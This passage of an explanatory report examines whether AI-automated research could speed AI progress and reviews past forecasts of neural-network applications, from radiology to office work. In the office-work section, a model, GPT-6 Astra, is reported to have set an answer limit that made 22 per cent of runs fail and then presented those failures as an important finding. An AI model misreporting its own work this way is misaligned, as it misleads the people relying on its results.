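Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of the predictions for 2025 mostly covers benchmark scores, revenue and similar quantities, so it provides little evidence about whether the forecast methods will arrive. The scenario places the breakthroughs in March 2027, 23 months after its publication in April 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo first estimated that progress was running at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to 75 per cent. If the 23 months are stretched in proportion, the breakthroughs would come in March 2028 at the first pace and in November 2027 at the second. When they first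 graded the predictions, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected a somewhat longer delay, with the scenario's rapid acceleration running from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Stretching the whole timeline by the same factor may also be the wrong correction. Most of the scenario's progress in methods comes in its last few months, when AI systems do the research. If those systems speed up research less than the scenario assumes, the later events could come years late even though the early ones were only slightly late.

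### When AI systems do the research

The argument for acceleration is that better AI systems do more AI research, which leads to better AI systems. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that if AI reached the level of top researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could already run the equivalent of millions of them, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The group includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as well as many academics.

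Whether progress would then accelerate depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. Economists measure this with the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. When both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if both triple every year, r is 1.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. If r is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems. Assuming that they never duplicate one another's work, the pace of progress is proportional to A^(1 − 1/r), where A is efficiency:

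| r | Time for each doubling of efficiency | Gain in efficiency before the pace is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer than the last | never |
| 1 | the same as the last | never |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter than the last | 1 million times |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter than the last | 130 times |

The range from 1.2 to 1.9 comes from Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast within about 18 months. But if r is 1.2, the arithmetic above holds only if r stays constant while efficiency rises a millionfold. Researchers have estimated r from a much smaller range of progress, and r would have to fall as efficiency approached any limit on what a chip can do.

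The value of r is calculated from the measured rate of algorithmic progress, so disagreement about that rate leads to disagreement about r. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives an r of 1. Using Ho's guess of a tenfold yearly gain for all of training instead gives 2.1. A forecaster who accepts an r of 1 should expect steady progress after full automation, while one who accepts 2.1 should expect progress to accelerate sharply.

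### Experiments and waiting

Adding researchers does not help much if they have to wait for chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to work other than the final training runs of its products. Researchers need some of that compute to test whether an idea works at large scale. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion if these tests must grow in step with the largest training runs. It could if small tests predict large runs well enough. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far research labour can replace experiments and got no clear answer.

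Scale dependence sets another limit. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

In an illustrative model with training compute fixed at 100, improving the quality of training methods from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving it further to 1,000 adds nothing, because there is too little compute to make use of the better methods. A million AI researchers would be unable to increase capability until someone built more data centres. The limit is less strict for real methods, and researchers may have focused on methods that need scale simply because compute kept growing.

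Some steps also take a fixed amount of time. A large training run can last three months or more. At ten times the present pace, a year's progress would take about five weeks, so each run would finish long after its methods were outdated. Developers could keep improving an existing model through post-training, as Chan and colleagues suggest, but nobody knows how large the gains would be.

### The work that remains

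AI systems are better at some research tasks than others, and the tasks they cannot do can limit overall progress. If two processes each take half of a training run's compute and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the whole run becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven gains to cause growth spurts that fade when the part that has not improved becomes the bottleneck. AI should help most where a result takes few resources to check, such as making a program run faster, and least with new architectures, whose value may show only in a large run.

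Tadepalli makes a similar distinction for research staff. Most earlier models assume that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. He finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. In his model, AI can do only a certain share of research tasks, and people do the rest. Given the degree of substitution he assumes, AI that could do half the tasks would raise research output to at most about six times what people produce alone, even with unlimited compute. If AI could do 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times.

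For acceleration to continue, the share of tasks done by AI and the efficiency of AI labour must both grow fast enough, each with returns above 1. The estimated returns are 3.45 for the share of tasks (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Because the estimate for efficiency is barely above 1, better methods are the more likely bottleneck. The model considers only whether AI labour can replace human labour and leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. Acceleration is the outcome in 49 per cent of its simulations, which may be too high.

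### A threshold for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues worked out how useful AI would have to be for progress to accelerate without more people or compute. They measure capability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. The condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- the returns to research, which they put at 1
- the extra research effort from one more index point
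- the index points gained per unit of algorithmic progress, about 6.5 when progress is on a natural logarithmic scale.

The second number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point.

Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. The best Claude models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was near zero, so the reported gain is about 9 per cent per point. The gain would have had to be about ninefold to reach the threshold on average. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 per cent per point over the same 16 points.

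The conclusion that AI remains below the threshold depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the figure from Anthropic's engineers. If efficiency only doubles each year, the threshold rises to about 24 per cent. The benefit per point has probably increased over time, so an average since early 2025 may understate what the newest models add.

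### What the laboratories report

Leading developers published several measurements of their own in 2026, which Chan and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues collect:

| Developer | Measure | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of approved code that AI wrote | Low single digits in January 2025, over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision | From about 1% to 26% in roughly half a year, to August 2026 |
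| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times as many in spring 2026 as in 2024 |
| Anthropic | How often the model made a better research decision than a person | 50% for models of 2025, 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Share of research compute used to run coding models internally | 100 times as large in July 2026 as six months earlier |

All of these figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work AI had led. The figures are strong evidence that developers have changed how they work, but much weaker evidence of faster progress in methods, because none measures how much compute the improvements saved. More lines of code can mean longer programs, and the growth in compute for coding models measures how much OpenAI used. People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced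 programmers believed AI tools had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down.

Direct tests of AI-run research give mixed results. One automated system produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. Models usually beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced staff can complete. ASI-Arch designed networks that beat their baseline by about a point. Cunningham and colleagues say many people have seen such systems make quick gains on a problem and then stall.

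### What forecasters expect

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters to estimate the probability that effective compute would grow by the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would triple the pace of growth, so if effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year.

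| Condition | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than people at open-ended research projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The specialists and the superforecasters both thought that post-training was the part most likely to speed up and that the growth of physical compute probably would not. They would mostly agree if AI succeeded at month-long projects. The specialists' estimate hardly changed under that assumption, which suggests that they either already expected such success or thought other obstacles would matter more. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the specialists considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters were much more doubtful.

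Eighteen people are too small a sample to generalize from, and some of them seem to have understood the question differently. They also answered before the reported changes at Anthropic and OpenAI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more confident in May 2026, when he gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. But he was forecasting what AI systems will be able to do, not how fast they will improve. If r is below 1, progress could slow down even if AI systems built every new model.

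## Predicted applications, and what happened

People predicted uses for neural networks decades before anyone measured algorithmic progress. These predictions can fail in more ways than forecasts of test scores can, because a network may perform a task well in the laboratory and still get little use.

### The perceptron

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, one of the first neural networks to learn from examples. In an article that summer, he announced a machine that would perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control" (Rosenblatt, 1958). According to Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, he also claimed that people could build brains that would reproduce themselves on an assembly line and be conscious of their existence. Newspapers that July also reported that later perceptrons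 would recognise people, call out their names and instantly translate speech.

The first demonstration was much more modest. After about 50 trials, a simulated perceptron learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. Rosenblatt then built the Mark I, which sorted images using a grid of 400 light sensors, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*.

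A perceptron outputs "yes" if the weighted total of its inputs exceeds a threshold, θ. Training adjusts only one layer of weights, so a perceptron can't do some very simple tasks, such as outputting "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on and "no" otherwise. With both inputs off, the total is 0, so θ must be at least 0. Each weight alone must exceed θ, so together they exceed 2θ, which is at least θ. The perceptron therefore wrongly outputs "yes" when both inputs are on.

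Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed such limits in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Extra layers remove this one, but researchers had no widely known way to train them until backpropagation became popular in 1986, and networks did not recognise ordinary photographs well until AlexNet in 2012. Phones now recognise faces and translate speech, so some of the 1958 predictions came true about half a century later, though nobody has shown that any machine is conscious. The delay was entirely technical, since there was no working product for anyone to regulate or refuse.

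### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. According to The New Republic, he thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. He based this on the rapid improvement of image recognition since AlexNet. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's prediction about deep learning from his advice to stop training radiologists.

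Early results seemed to support the prediction. A year later, Andrew Ng's group at Stanford reported that a network diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists, and Ng publicly wondered about the future of radiologists' jobs, according to The Economist's *AI, radiology and the future of work*. But the test covered only one disease and used only 420 X-rays. In 2018 Zech and colleagues found that similar networks often did worse on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of the training images.

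Some of the best evidence since then comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a reading with AI support. In the AI group, a network scored each mammogram for risk, then two radiologists read those with the highest scores and one read the rest. Screening with AI support found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent less reading. In the final results, published in early 2026, the AI group had no more cancers surface between screenings than the other group. The trial shows that a network and a radiologist together can do better than two radiologists, but it did not test the network alone.

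General-purpose models have done worse on difficult cases. In a 2025 test of 50 such cases, radiologists got 83 per cent right and GPT-5 got 30 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro reached 51 per cent that November, and newer models may well do better. Hinton's prediction seems right for some kinds of image but not yet for everything a radiologist reads.

His advice would have done harm if followed. According to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10 per cent in ten years, and caseloads rose by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025. *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* (Radiology Business, 2025) reports that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55 per cent since 2016, to 400. Training often takes five or six years,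 so a halt to taking new trainees in 2016 would have cut the supply of new radiologists from about 2021, while caseloads were rising. The New Republic's writer, a doctor in training, knows a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

Hospitals do use the technology. One Mayo Clinic radiologist saves 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image with a tool she helped develop, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that Hinton has since admitted he focused too narrowly on image analysis and now expects AI to make radiologists more efficient and more accurate.

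### Driverless cars

Better image recognition also led car and technology companies to promise driverless cars by specific dates:

| Who made the promise | Promise | Due | Position at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people can use self-driving cars | 2017 | A small trial near Phoenix, mostly with safety drivers |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | No such demonstration |
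| Mark Fields, Ford, 2016 | A ride service with cars that have no steering wheel | 2021 | No such service |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | Almost none |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | None |

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a taxi service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Baidu reported about 250,000 a week in China in autumn 2025. Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in every car. Waymo's figure is about 57,000 rides a day, while Uber arranges around 40 million rides and deliveries a day worldwide. Driverless taxis are a real business, but still a very small part of the market that the forecasters expected them to take over.

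Driverless cars must be extremely reliable, and that reliability is hard to demonstrate. American drivers have about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet with the same accident rate would have a chance of e^(−rN) of covering N miles without a fatal accident, where r is 1.09 × 10^-8. That chance falls to 5 per cent at about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation published this calculation in 2016, when test fleets had driven a tiny fraction of that distance.

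Developers can learn sooner from less serious crashes, which are more common. In its own analysis of 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, Waymo found about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. Rare situations still cause problems, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses.

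### Machine translation

The use of neural networks for translation spread much faster. Attention soon improved recurrent networks, as LeCun, Bengio and Hinton had predicted in 2015. In September 2016 Google began to replace its old translation system with an LSTM that had attention. Human raters found about 60 per cent fewer errors on average than with the old system, though the test used isolated, simple sentences. Google started with all of its Chinese-to-English translations, about 18 million a day, and moved other languages over in the following months.

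In AI Impacts' survey that year, the median respondent expected machines to translate as well as a fluent amateur by 2024. Google's system did not yet meet that standard, but hundreds of millions of people were already using machine translation. The service was free and on their phones, and a reader who wants the gist of a web page can tolerate a few mistakes.

Claims that machine translation matched human quality were premature. Microsoft announced in March 2018 that its system matched human translators on Chinese news. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk then asked professional translators to compare whole documents rather than single sentences, and the translators clearly preferred the human versions. Testing one sentence at a time misses errors such as translating the same name in two ways. People in Rosenblatt's era imagined instant translation of speech, and modern language models offer it, but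 a mistranslated contract or medical instruction can still do enough harm to justify paying a person to check the translation.

### Proteins and drugs

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. For decades biologists worked out these shapes by slow laboratory methods. In November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which uses attention to relate distant parts of the chain, predicted many of them in a blind contest about as accurately as laboratory experiments could. Venki Ramakrishnan, then president of the Royal Society, said the advance had come decades before many people in the field would have predicted.

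Scientists also adopted AlphaFold quickly. DeepMind freely released the program in 2021 and more than 200 million predicted structures in 2022. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that 17 per cent of biology preprints acknowledged using large language models, nearly as many as acknowledged specialised tools such as AlphaFold. These acknowledgements show that scientists used the tools, but not how much the tools helped.

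Drugs have taken longer. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, who leads both Google DeepMind and the drug company Isomorphic Labs, hoped to have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year. A year later Isomorphic moved the target to the end of 2026. Other companies reached clinical trials first. In a trial with 71 patients, the highest dose of Insilico Medicine's rentosertib raised the lung capacity of people with a scarring lung disease by an average of 98 millilitres in 12 weeks, while patients on a placebo lost 20. The result is promising, but the trial was far too small to establish that the drug works. By the end of 2025, regulators had not approved any drug designed by a neural network.

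General-purpose models have also begun to design proteins. OpenAI says that 35 of 322 laboratory-made proteins based on shapes from GPT-6.2 bound to their targets (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*). Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.2 accurately modelled 28 of 34 capsids, the protein shells that carry gene therapies into cells (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*). It did so by running two existing open-source models. Both results come from the companies themselves, and a protein that binds to its target still has to be safe and effective in patients.

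### Software

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. By Anthropic's own count, AI wrote a little over 80 per cent of the company's code in May 2026, so the forecast was too early even there. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of Python functions by American developers, based mostly on code that predates today's autonomous agents. It also estimated that code contributions rose by only 3.6 per cent.

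The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of what people gain from it. In Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the data cover more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. The study matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The earlier date matters because many people who seem not to use AI now may be using it privately. The effects of autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together were:

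| Measure of output | Level with all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (new published versions) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work, such as reviewing code. The ease of replacing one with the other is the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25, meaning that more code is a poor replacement for review. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, output at a single stage is

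Y = (½A^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where A is the code coming in and H is human work. Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26 per cent.

The study is observational, and developers may adopt new tools just as they start a busy period. That explanation is less likely because the same method showed no such jump for coding tools without AI. The number of releases is also an imperfect measure, since one release today could contain more improvements than one did before.

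Data on users suggest that this doesn't hide a large gain. More new apps appeared on the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them, or on SourceForge, an older download site. More of the new apps failed to find a modest audience. They may be worse, or people may need more time to discover them. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could lie.

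### Office work

In 2025, Amodei also warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, a forecast that runs until 2030. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amodei has since said AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work. For now, people can test whether models do entry-level white-collar work well enough for an employer to give it to them.

In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026), a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of runs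 returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

Epoch AI repeated the test in November with six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even the two that led its general index of capabilities.

A model that meets most requirements can still complete very few tasks. If a task has ten independent requirements and a model has a 65 per cent chance of meeting each, it meets all ten 1.3 per cent of the time. It would need a chance of about 93 per cent on each to complete half of such tasks. Real requirements are not independent, but a larger test shows a similar gap. The AA-Briefcase benchmark has 91 tasks from office projects that last several weeks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score but satisfied every criterion on 3 per cent of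 the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

An MIT study found that models in late 2025 produced work usable without edits on roughly 65 per cent of tasks, but had a less than 50 per cent chance of producing superior work, whatever the task's length (Fortune (2026)). Employers who only need adequate work can therefore automate sooner than Epoch AI's results suggest. Imas had seen no productivity gain from AI in earlier American data, but thought in March 2026 that the revised figures showed the first signs of one (*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*).

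### Mathematical research

In a 2023 essay, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that he expected the AI of 2026, used properly and combined with the right tools, to be a "trustworthy co-author" in mathematical research. Those tools included web search, algebra software and programs that check formal proofs. Developers have since built much of this combination, using reasoning training and proofs in Lean.

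The technical part of the forecast has held up very well. Part of the evidence is the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. Anthropic also says that 1,000 agents based on Claude Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer could check (Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2*). Its Opus 5.5 model had completed only 26 per cent in 18 hours. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a five-year project in 2024 to formalise only part of the proof.

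"Trustworthy" is harder to judge. Even when a proof is written in Lean, a person has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. An expert has to read a prose proof in full, and models can now write such proofs faster than experts can read them. In November Anthropic posted a proof that no mathematician had checked, according to a headline in Linford's newsletter. No licence or payment rule restricts mathematicians' use of models, so the main limit on use is the time people need to read and understand proofs.

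### What held use back

People often blame slow adoption on institutions, arguing that the technology itself was ready. One way to test this explanation is to look for a place where the supposed obstacle was missing.

Regulation probably wasn't the main reason driverless cars came late. Arizona explicitly allowed cars without drivers in March 2018, when large companies were already testing there. Waymo didn't open its service to the general public until late 2020, and no rival did so sooner. Regulators mattered more later. In October 2023, California suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the service a year later. But the accident was a failure of reliability, and Waymo kept its permits and grew.

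Drug trials take years, both because the law requires it and because even a better network can't show in a month whether a treatment is safe for five years. But trial length explains only part of the delay. Some early drug candidates from AI companies reached patients and had disappointing results. BenevolentAI's eczema drug, for example, failed to beat a placebo in 2023. The methods are also incomplete, because predicting a protein's shape does not reveal whether blocking that protein will cure a disease.

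Rules play a part in radiology. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, and it is unclear who would be liable if a program missed a tumour. But a hospital can obey the payment rule and still use AI to employ fewer radiologists, since the Swedish trial cut their reading workload by 44 per cent without removing them. American hospitals hired more radiologists instead. Cheaper and faster scans increased demand, and radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and carry out procedures. If the number of radiologists rose 10 per cent and total cases rose 25 per cent, each radiologist handles roughly 14 per cent more cases, though the two figures cover different periods.

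Releases grew far less than code did, even though software needs no licence and many developers on GitHub work on their own projects. Slow management at large companies is therefore not the only obstacle. It is less clear whether human review is a bottleneck in itself or is slow because the code isn't good enough, in which case better models would remove the delay.

In office work, Epoch AI's staff now partly automate simple chart-making. Epoch AI dropped this task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart at the first attempt. The staff handed the work over as soon as the quality was good enough, so the method had been the obstacle to automating it. Removing such tasks also means that the remaining ones will always look unsolved, and the test's score will understate progress.

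The harm an unnoticed mistake can do explains much of the difference between these cases. A passenger or a patient can be hurt far more by one than someone reading a foreign web page. Biologists can check an important AlphaFold prediction in the laboratory before they rely on it. Networks of the same quality can come into use earlier for translation than for driving, so average accuracy is a poor basis for forecasting when a method will be used.

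### The forecasts people remember

Hinton's remark and Musk's promises are famous because they were wrong. A collection of famous failures will make forecasters look always too optimistic, however accurate they are in general, because it leaves out the successes. Such a collection can also misrepresent a forecast. *Geoffrey Hinton*, a page on the website Boys Who Cried AI, lists his prediction as due in 2021 and omits his remark that it might take ten years. It counts the prediction as wrong because the number of radiologists has grown, although the words it quotes are about how well deep learning would read scans.

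People tend to forget forecasts that were too pessimistic. In their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to program. Google's cars were driving on public roads by 2010. Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write down all the rules, but networks later learned much of the task from examples.

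Some of the most widely used applications had no well-known forecast. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview in November 2022, and analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later. Ten years ago, few people predicted that programs would produce convincing pictures on request. According to Epoch AI, by December 2026 American adults could identify images from recent models only 54 per cent of the time, close to chance, compared with about 71 per cent for early Midjourney models.

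The record can also be biased towards successes, because companies publicise them and choose which results to release. Most of the scientific claims from late 2026 come from the developers. A fairer record would start from all the predictions made before the results were known, as the surveys and forecasting contests do. Those mostly covered tasks and test scores, so there is no comparable record of predictions about when applications would come into everyday use.
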